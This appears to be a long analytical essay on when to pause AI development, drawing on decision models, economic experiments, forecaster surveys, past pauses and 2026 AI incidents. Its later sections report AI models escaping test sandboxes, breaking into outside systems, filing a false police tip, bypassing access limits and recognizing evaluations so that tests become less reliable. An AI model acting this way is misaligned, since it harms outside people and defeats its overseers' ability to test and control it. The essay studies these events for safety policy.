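Bostrom would mostly hurry until a capable system exists and then pause. Gan would usually pause as soon as AI can automate software engineering, before it becomes much stronger. They disagree partly because Bostrom assumes that safety research becomes 11 to 23 times as fast once the real system is available, far more than the tripling that Gan considers.

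Bostrom's and Gan's models also differ on how dangerous a system is before launch. In Bostrom's model, it is harmless while it stays in the laboratory. In Gan's, both training it and keeping it in use are dangerous, and the state hazard is about 0.6 a month by the end of full-speed development.

If we add such a hazard to Bostrom's basic condition, the best length of pause depends heavily on the hazard's size. Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent when the system is ready. Pausing for the first 3.6 months, when safety work is rapid, is worthwhile as long as the waiting system's extinction hazard is below about 17 percent a year. Continuing into the following year, when progress is slower, is worthwhile only if the hazard is below about 2 percent a year. If the hazard is near Gan's, the planner should not pause once the system is ready, and should have done the safety work earlier.

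Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have done more good. But a late pause has to fit within the leader's head start over its rivals, which Bostrom puts at a few months for the leading company and the AI Futures Project puts at four to eight months for the leading country. A pause of 3.6 months might fit, but one of 1.3 years would need an agreement with the rivals. Laboratories in a race would turn down many delays that would benefit them all.

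## Experiments and surveys: do people wait, and what do they expect to learn?

The planners in Bostrom's and Gan's simulations calculate the best plan and follow it. Real people may not wait when waiting would be better, or may wait for evidence that never changes their minds. Economists have studied in the laboratory whether people wait when they should, and forecasters have tried to estimate how far new evidence would change beliefs about AI risk.

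### Do people keep their options open?

Rauchs and Willinger tested Henry's irreversibility effect on students, who first chose a portfolio that determined how flexible they would be in a later investment decision. The students chose more flexible portfolios when they could expect more information before the second decision, as Henry predicted. In a companion article, *Experiments on Sequential Decision-Making* (1996), Rauchs and Willinger looked for the effect without making specific assumptions about how people decide. The results support the direction of the effect, but people who choose more flexibility when they expect to learn more may still wait too long or not long enough.

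In *Learning to hesitate*, Descamps, Massoni and Page (2019) measured how long people wait. They asked 162 students at an Australian university to guess which of two urns a computer had picked. One urn held six white balls and four black ones, and the other held the reverse. Students saw another ball from the urn every two seconds, paying for each one, until they stopped and guessed. A correct guess won A$20 and a wrong one won nothing. Each student played 80 rounds, one of which counted for payment.

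To win the most on average, students should keep buying balls at 10 cents each until one color leads by five, which gives their guess an 88 percent chance of being right. At 50 cents they should stop at a lead of two, with a 69 percent chance, and at a dollar they should buy only one ball. The students bought too few balls when balls were cheap and too many when they were expensive, which lost them 10 to 25 percent of what they could have won. They improved with practice when the balls were fairly expensive.

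If this pattern carried over to AI, people would do too little safety testing, because testing takes few resources compared with what is at stake. But delaying adoption to allow for testing may mean giving up large benefits, and in that case the same pattern would lead people to wait too long.

In the urn game, waiting brings evidence about a fixed fact. In *Learning to wait* (Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, 2009), people instead waited for an investment to become more valuable. They watched its value move up and down at random, and the opportunity could vanish at any moment. Investing was irreversible and paid the current value minus a fixed cost. The best plan is to wait until the value exceeds the cost by a certain margin, which is larger when waiting is worth more. In the treatment with the largest margin, this meant waiting until the value reached about 1.8 times the cost.

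The 69 subjects invested at close to the best time when waiting was worth little. They invested too early when it was worth more, but came close to the best plan by the last 20 of their 80 rounds. An earlier version of the paper, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, reports that subjects reliably became more patient after losing money by investing early. Their reactions to missing an opportunity varied more from person to person but were stronger on average.

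In *Does timing matter?*, Ihli, Maart-Noelck and Musshoff had farmers decide when to invest in agricultural technology and when to give it up. Like students, the farmers learned to take the value of waiting into account as they repeated the decisions.

### When a rival can move first

Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, ran a similar investment game with 72 subjects, who played some rounds alone and others in groups of three. In a group, only the first to invest got the opportunity. In the treatment where waiting was worth most, an investor with a cost of 65 should wait until the value reaches 117 when alone, but only until it reaches about 70 against two rivals.

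The subjects invested much earlier when they had rivals. When they played alone, they waited longer in the treatment where waiting was worth more, but in groups the treatment had no significant effect on when they invested. We would expect this from Tan's model of an AI race, since a contest for a single prize removes most of the reason to wait.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, added a danger to the race. They recruited 471 people online and analyzed the choices of 338. Each person ran a company in a race against one other player. In every round, players chose to develop their technology safely, which moved them one step, or unsafely, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

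The company in front at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and tied companies split them. But a winner who had taken risks could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players also received a flat £2, and their total bonus could not exceed £5.

Players chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would help explain their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

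They then looked for other explanations. After a player had played safely, the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafely. In the type of analysis they had registered beforehand, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, that figure falls to 1.3 and is no longer statistically significant.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker still. When both players had just played safely, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result is barely statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis of all situations together, players who were ahead took slightly more risks, if anything. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these findings as exploratory and warn against interpreting them as cause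 and effect.

The rules also gave players a good reason to take some risk. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays safely. A player who does the same ties and earns 59 tokens. Playing one round unsafely would win the race and, even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, bring only a 10 percent chance of a setback, so expected earnings would rise to about 99 tokens. Much of the unsafe play may therefore have been a sensible way to make money.

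Players knew the risk from the start and could learn nothing more about it by waiting, so the experiment is evidence about racing, not about quasi-option value. Also, only the winner suffered the setback, whereas the catastrophe in Tan's model hits both sides, so real racers might have even less reason to hold back.

### What a £2 prize can show about extinction

These experiments are good evidence of which way people respond to information and to rivals. The subjects mostly responded as the theory predicts, and larger stakes probably wouldn't reverse the direction. But how long the subjects waited is very weak evidence of how long a government would delay a technology that might kill everyone.

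The repeated rounds weaken the comparison with AI more than the small prizes do. Oprea's subjects needed about 60 attempts to approach the best plan, but a society deciding whether to deploy a potentially lethal AI may get only one. The early rounds are therefore more relevant, and in those rounds people tended to invest too soon when waiting was worth most.

The feedback would also be one-sided. Subjects who invested too early lost money and became more patient, but nobody would learn from an extinction. During a delay, people would see others dying of diseases that AI might have cured, but not the catastrophe they might have avoided. If they reacted to missed opportunities as strongly as Oprea's subjects did, even a wise delay could soon look like a mistake. This is speculative, since governments and companies do not make decisions the way students do.

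### How far forecasters expect to change their minds

Even a patient planner benefits from waiting only if it brings useful evidence. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, to discuss threats to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing persuasive arguments, changed neither group's views much.

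Some critics thought the two sides had not talked enough. In April and May 2023, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues therefore had 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI spend eight weeks on the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. The median skeptic worked on the question for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave the public and political response to AI as the reason, so the debate itself changed the forecasts even less than these figures suggest.

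Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the long-term danger. One of the best of about 250 ideas was whether METR, an organization that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents by about 5 percent, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

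One reason is that the two sides wanted different evidence. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The skeptics looked for evidence of AI seeking power in harmful ways, or of new lethal technologies. They also expected the danger at different times. The median concerned participant thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, whereas the median skeptic said 2450. Their estimates of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40 and 30 percent. Someone who expects the danger centuries from now has little reason to be reassured or alarmed by a test result in 2030.

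The Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on 38 of the 2022 tournament's shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, so the results gave neither group a reason to defer to the other about extinction. Both groups had underestimated AI progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel that can track how people's views change. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question twice, nine months apart. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, but one level is the difference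 between electricity and agriculture. The question was about AI's importance, and people may change their view of that without changing their beliefs about its danger.

In its next survey of the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert said 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and 10 percent if it was rapid. Finding out which kind of progress occurs should therefore change experts' forecasts a great deal. However, the forecasters thought rapid progress would raise the danger by leaving society less time to adapt, so part of the difference is a change in the hazard rather than better knowledge of it. A pause in development would also prevent people from learning how fast AI would otherwise advance.

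### From a change in belief to a value of waiting

Rosenberg and colleagues rank questions by their "value of information", which they define as how much the answer is likely to change someone's belief. A planner deciding whether to wait needs to know how much the answer would improve the decision, and the two measures can be very different.

They illustrate a fairly informative question with two forecasters. A concerned forecaster initially puts the risk at 25 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of an answer that would lower that estimate to 6.2 percent. The opposite answer would raise it to 29.7 percent. A skeptic initially puts the risk at 1 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of an answer that would raise that estimate to 3.4 percent. The opposite answer would lower it to 0.4 percent. At least half of the participants on each side had found a question roughly as informative as this.

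Suppose each forecaster is the planner, using these figures as the belief p that AI is dangerous. This is a simplification, because the forecasts also reflect how well people are likely to respond to the danger. As in the first example of waiting for a test, safe AI brings a gain of 100 and dangerous AI a loss of 500, so the planner should adopt AI whenever p is below 16.7 percent.

The concerned planner would not adopt AI at a 25 percent risk of extinction but would at 6.2 percent, for an expected gain of 62.8. The evidence has a 20 percent chance of lowering the planner's estimate to 6.2 percent, so it is worth 12.6 before discounting. The skeptic would adopt AI at a risk of 1, 3.4 or 0.4 percent, so the same kind of evidence is worth nothing to the skeptic.

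If the loss is 5,000 instead, the planner should adopt AI only when p is below 2 percent, and the results reverse. The concerned planner would now not adopt AI even after good news. The skeptic would adopt AI at 1 percent, for an expected gain of 49, but not at 3.4 percent, where adoption would lose 72 on average. A 20 percent chance of avoiding that loss is worth about 14.

| Loss if AI is dangerous | Adopt if p is below | Value of evidence to the concerned planner | Value of evidence to the skeptic |
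|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16.7% | 12.6 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2.0% | 0 | 14 |

The evidence moves beliefs by the same amount in both rows, and whether someone should care about it depends only on the size of the loss. One skeptic in the study made a similar point about policy, arguing that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25 percent chance, because both were far too high. Anyone who thinks this way can agree with the concerned group about what to do while still disagreeing about p.

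Evidence also has to arrive soon enough. If a year's delay reduces later gains and losses by 5 percent, the skeptic facing a loss of 5,000 should wait up to about five years for the answer. The questions in the 2023 study could take until 2030 to resolve, so a skeptic at the time would have done better to adopt AI than to wait that long.

The skeptic's calculation also assumes that bad news would stop adoption. If it did so only half the time, the evidence would be worth about 7 instead of 14, and the longest worthwhile wait would fall to less than three years. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This is a reason not to assume that governments would stop adoption, although the forecast was not about how they would respond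 to strong evidence of an extinction risk.

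## Observation: what testing, deployment and past pauses have taught

The forecasters of 2023 had to guess what researchers would learn about dangerous AI by 2030. By the end of 2026, developers and governments had already caught AI systems breaking out of test environments, attacking real companies and getting around restrictions. Nearly all of this evidence came from testing, training and companies' own use of their models, so society could have obtained it without any public release. This supports the case for waiting to learn. However, the tests are becoming less reliable, developers sometimes took months to notice what their systems had done, and some of the tests affected people outside the laboratory.

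### What testers found

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 systems. The time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Testers could still get around the protections of every system they tested. This is measured safety progress, but it concerns people misusing AI, not AI escaping human control.

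Anthropic looked for the second problem in invented scenarios, where models took harmful actions involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. The company has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but follow-up work found agents altering records and hiding changes to code. Developers who correct a model's behavior on a known test can't be sure that they have corrected it elsewhere.

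Accidents in 2026 provided more direct evidence. In July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

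Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a government test that went wrong in a similar way. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

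Claude models also gained unauthorized access to outside systems in four other cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The error doesn't fully explain the behavior, because Claude Mythos 5 still attacked the systems after researchers edited one record to make it clearer that they were real. However, Anthropic found that Claude kept to its assigned exercise, never tried to hide what it had done and sometimes tried to stop. The company thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking for a cyberattack.

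Small tests find common failures much more easily than rare ones. If an AI system did something disastrous once in a thousand runs, a test of 43 runs would miss it 96 percent of the time. A planner who delays deployment to run more tests also accepts some risk from the testing itself, and that risk probably grows as the systems become more capable. Most of the earlier models leave this risk out.

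### Tests that models recognize

A test is informative only if a dangerous model is likely to fail it, but models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. In the results behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A safe model might notice the same thing, so this is not evidence that the model is dangerous. But it makes a good result less reassuring, because a dangerous model might behave well only when it thinks researchers are watching. In the first example of testing, a clean result from a test that catches half of dangerous AIs lowered a 10 percent belief to 5.3 percent. If half of the AIs that would have failed recognized the test and behaved well, the belief should fall only to 7.7 percent. If nine in ten did so, it should fall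 only to 9.5 percent, and the planner would have learned almost nothing by waiting. A planner who didn't know that the test had stopped working would be even worse off, because they would adopt AI thinking the chance of danger was 5.3 percent.

Researchers can also watch what a model does and read the reasoning it writes down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, call an AI agent "monitorable" to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. In AISI's tests of unreleased models, they tracked the properties that make this possible and found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, AISI reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

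AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Auditing largely determines ℓ, the rate of learning while waiting, and the other two largely determine m, the rate of learning from deployment. The extinction model treated both rates as constant, but they may well fall as AI becomes more capable. If so, a planner should do more of the learning now and not expect researchers to understand a much stronger system as well as they understand today's. This counts against Bostrom's advice to hurry to a capable system and then pause to test it, because that plan needs the tests to work well once the system is capable.

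### How long developers took to notice

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of misconduct. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that should have required a token or payment, and got around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

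The developers noticed these and the other incidents of 2026 at very different speeds.

| Incident | Setting | Time before the developer noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system, January | Cybersecurity evaluation | About seven months |
| Three other intrusions by Claude models | Cybersecurity evaluations | Unnoticed until a review in July |
| OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face's systems, July | Cybersecurity evaluation | Security response began the day after an internal service failed |
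| Claude Haiku 4.5 submits a false tip to the Philadelphia police, July | Evaluation or internal use | About two months, including the time to report it |
| An OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot, September | Training | Under 15 minutes |

Fortune reported the case of the false tip, which concerned unsolved murders. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic found its first three intrusions only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review about 141,000 evaluation runs. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that neither Anthropic nor the affected organizations had noticed anything at the time. The review missed the January incident, which staff found in August while collecting records for METR, the testing organization. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found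 no other cases as serious.

Slow discovery matters more when the hazard is higher. If a dangerous AI has an extinction hazard of 5 percent a year, the chance that it kills everyone during a seven-month delay in discovering the danger is about 3 percent. At 5 percent a month, the chance is about 30 percent.

Detection seems to be getting faster. In the September incident, a person began checking the alarm within three minutes, although OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic detector that blocks attempts to escape from a test environment before the model can carry them out. Such systems improve a developer's chance of acting on a warning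 in time, provided that the monitor recognizes the warning.

### What public release adds

None of the incidents in the table required public release. Internal use can also reveal failures that small tests would miss. A failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks would go unseen in 43 test runs 99.6 percent of the time, but a company whose staff gave the model 10,000 tasks a day would see it about once a day.

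OpenAI found during internal use that a model that works on long tasks took steps that each looked acceptable but together could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. It withdrew the model from internal use, then built new tests from the incidents. The company argues that tests are most useful when they resemble the work a model will do, which is hard to achieve without letting someone use it.

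Public release mainly shows what outsiders do with a model. After a release, OpenAI searches across accounts for people using its models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Evidence of such misuse can't exist before outsiders have access, and the same is probably true of evidence of the harms to education and jobs that Gans discusses.

Developers try to get some of both kinds of evidence by releasing models gradually. OpenAI trains a model in isolation, then lets employees use it, then offers it to the public, and reviews its safety before each step. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also offer some models to selected partners first. Each stage exposes the model to more people and more kinds of work while it is still fairly easy to withdraw. If the first few thousand users reveal most of what can be learned, as in the model by Guerreiro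 and colleagues, gradual release is much better than releasing to everyone at once.

This argument is good for harms that grow with the number of users, but weaker for an AI that could escape, because one user may be enough. OpenAI describes the move from isolated research to internal use as a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal systems. If a single escape could be fatal, much of the extinction hazard would already be present at that stage. It could be more than 45 percent of it, the share at which a small trial stopped being better than full deployment in the earlier example.

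### Ordinary failures and the next model

These incidents should raise p, the believed probability that AI could cause extinction, by more if a safe AI would rarely have failed in the same way. Suppose p starts at 10 percent and a dangerous AI would certainly have produced such incidents by now. Then p should rise to only 12 percent if a safe AI would have produced them 80 percent of the time, but to 36 percent if it would have produced them 20 percent of the time. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and people who disagreed about AI before 2026 can treat the same incidents as either weak or strong evidence of danger.

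OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". In the extinction model, a warning proves that AI is dangerous, and the planner then gives AI up for good. OpenAI instead strengthened its security and went on developing AI. That may have been reasonable for a failure of this size, but it means such incidents should not count fully towards m.

Long periods without serious trouble are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* argued that the company's summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 put the risk at "very low but not negligible". According to SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing*, much of this confidence came from the model's similarity to earlier ones that people had used widely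 without signs of deliberate misconduct.

When Anthropic published that report, nobody had noticed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into an outside system during an evaluation. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that developers may see no signs of trouble because they haven't looked closely enough.

The argument from similarity also weakens with every large increase in ability, since safe use of existing models provides little evidence about the danger of moving to a stronger one (Gan's step hazard). A company that becomes slightly more confident after each uneventful release may be showing the weak optimism that Koh and Sanguanmoo describe.

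The same company's models can look safe or unsafe depending on the setting. There were four serious incidents in 481 million records, or about one in 120 million, but Mythos 5 exceeded its instructions in about a fifth of AISI's runs. The records cover many kinds of work, while in AISI's runs testers had asked the model to hack, with its safeguards off. An AI with a real opportunity to take control from humans would also be in an unusual situation, so the low rate in ordinary work may not be very relevant.

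### Acting before the evidence is complete

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". AI advances quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may impose measures that prove useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected.

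The 2025 edition described two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments and companies can agree in advance which findings will trigger which safeguards, or they can require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. The second approach delays releases that would otherwise go ahead without that evidence.

OpenAI has proposed applying a similar rule even earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, this documentation would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI admits that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge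 at each level.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues for at least "building the brakes", so that society can slow AI down if stronger evidence of danger appears. This is close to the reasoning of Arrow, Fisher and Henry. Carlsmith adds that evidence could also weaken the case for slowing down, since international restrictions might concentrate power or help authoritarian countries, which could be worse than the remaining risk from AI. The brakes are valuable partly because nobody has to decide yet whether to use them. Past pauses make it easier to judge whether anyone could use them well.

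### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease or cancer. The halt was voluntary, and scientists generally observed it.

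About seven months later, in February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its risk. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

Scientists used the halt mainly to agree on precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them. They learned much less about how dangerous the altered bacteria were. Some of the best evidence about the danger came from experiments after the halt. In 1979, for example, researchers working under strict containment reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus did not infect mice. The NIH gradually relaxed its rules as such evidence accumulated.

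The halt therefore made the later learning safer, but most of that learning required experiments. This supports a small trial over an indefinite wait, provided that containment works. Biologists could weaken a bacterium so that it would probably die if it escaped. AI developers have no equally good safeguard, and several of their systems escaped in 2026.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, sometimes to learn how a natural virus might become more dangerous. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, later said that the pause had affected 21 projects, 10 of which received exemptions.

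The pause lasted more than three years. During that time the government commissioned a risk and benefit analysis of more than 1,000 pages from a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific. The analysts had too little data on laboratory accidents to estimate the absolute risk with confidence, so they mostly compared the risks of different experiments. An advisory board then recommended extra review for the most dangerous proposals. In December 2017 the government adopted such a review and lifted the pause.

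Analysts could have done this work while the experiments continued, since they relied on existing data and calculation. The halt removed the danger from the paused experiments while officials decided on rules, but it didn't supply the missing figures, because stopping experiments doesn't show how often laboratories make mistakes. Three years of deliberation also didn't settle the argument. In May 2025 the White House ordered new restrictions on such research, including another pause in some funding.

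The case is a warning about long AI pauses without a research program, because a planner can wait for years and gain little more than a better procedure for making the same judgment.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI's pauses were much shorter. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while researchers studied smaller runs.

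The company used the pause to isolate its research systems better, test them against simulated attacks and expand its monitoring, which takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. These improvements required at least a partial halt, because running the models in the old environment would have left the same weaknesses open. This work improved safety more than it added to knowledge of the hazard.

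On August 7, OpenAI decided that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber ability in its safety policy. By September 1, after more evaluations, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet that level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without a human directing the individual steps. OpenAI therefore learned something important while waiting, in less than a month, but it did not need to pause training to do so, because researchers were testing a model that already existed. It responded by strengthening the safeguards for Astra's release rather than deciding against releasing it.

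Anthropic did not follow with a similar pause. Axios reported on August 19 that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require one. Three weeks later, Anthropic disclosed the January intrusion, which it had just discovered.

OpenAI's second pause began on September 20, after the agent in training contacted an outside chatbot through a flaw in the network settings. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, found the cause and added two independent barriers. It could have investigated the flaw without pausing, but other agents might have used the same route in the meantime. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but OpenAI itself judged when it had met that condition.

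During the pause, the company also delayed releasing another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. That decision depended on evaluating the model and would have been possible without a halt in training.

Eleven days is long enough to fix a known flaw but very short for learning whether AI could cause extinction. Finding no danger in eleven days would lower the estimated probability that it could from 10 percent to 5 percent only if researchers could expose a dangerous AI within about two weeks on average. No evidence from 2026 suggests that they can do this for a danger they have not already identified.

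A halt can slow learning if it covers testing as well as training. Some of OpenAI's evaluations stopped in August along with the training, although the company prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to more secure systems. After its own incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most evaluation activity only around October 1. For several weeks, the British government had less opportunity to learn about the abilities that most worried it.

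Carlsmith makes a related criticism of proposals to shut down nearly all AI development, because they may also stop the alignment research that the delay is supposed to allow. A pause meant for learning has to leave researchers with systems to study and secure places to study them. It also has to fit the time available, and a company that slows down while it is ahead, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", has only until its rivals catch up. If the leading company is a few months ahead, as Bostrom estimates, OpenAI could pause for two weeks in August and eleven days in September without losing its lead, but not for as long as the pause on gain-of-function research.
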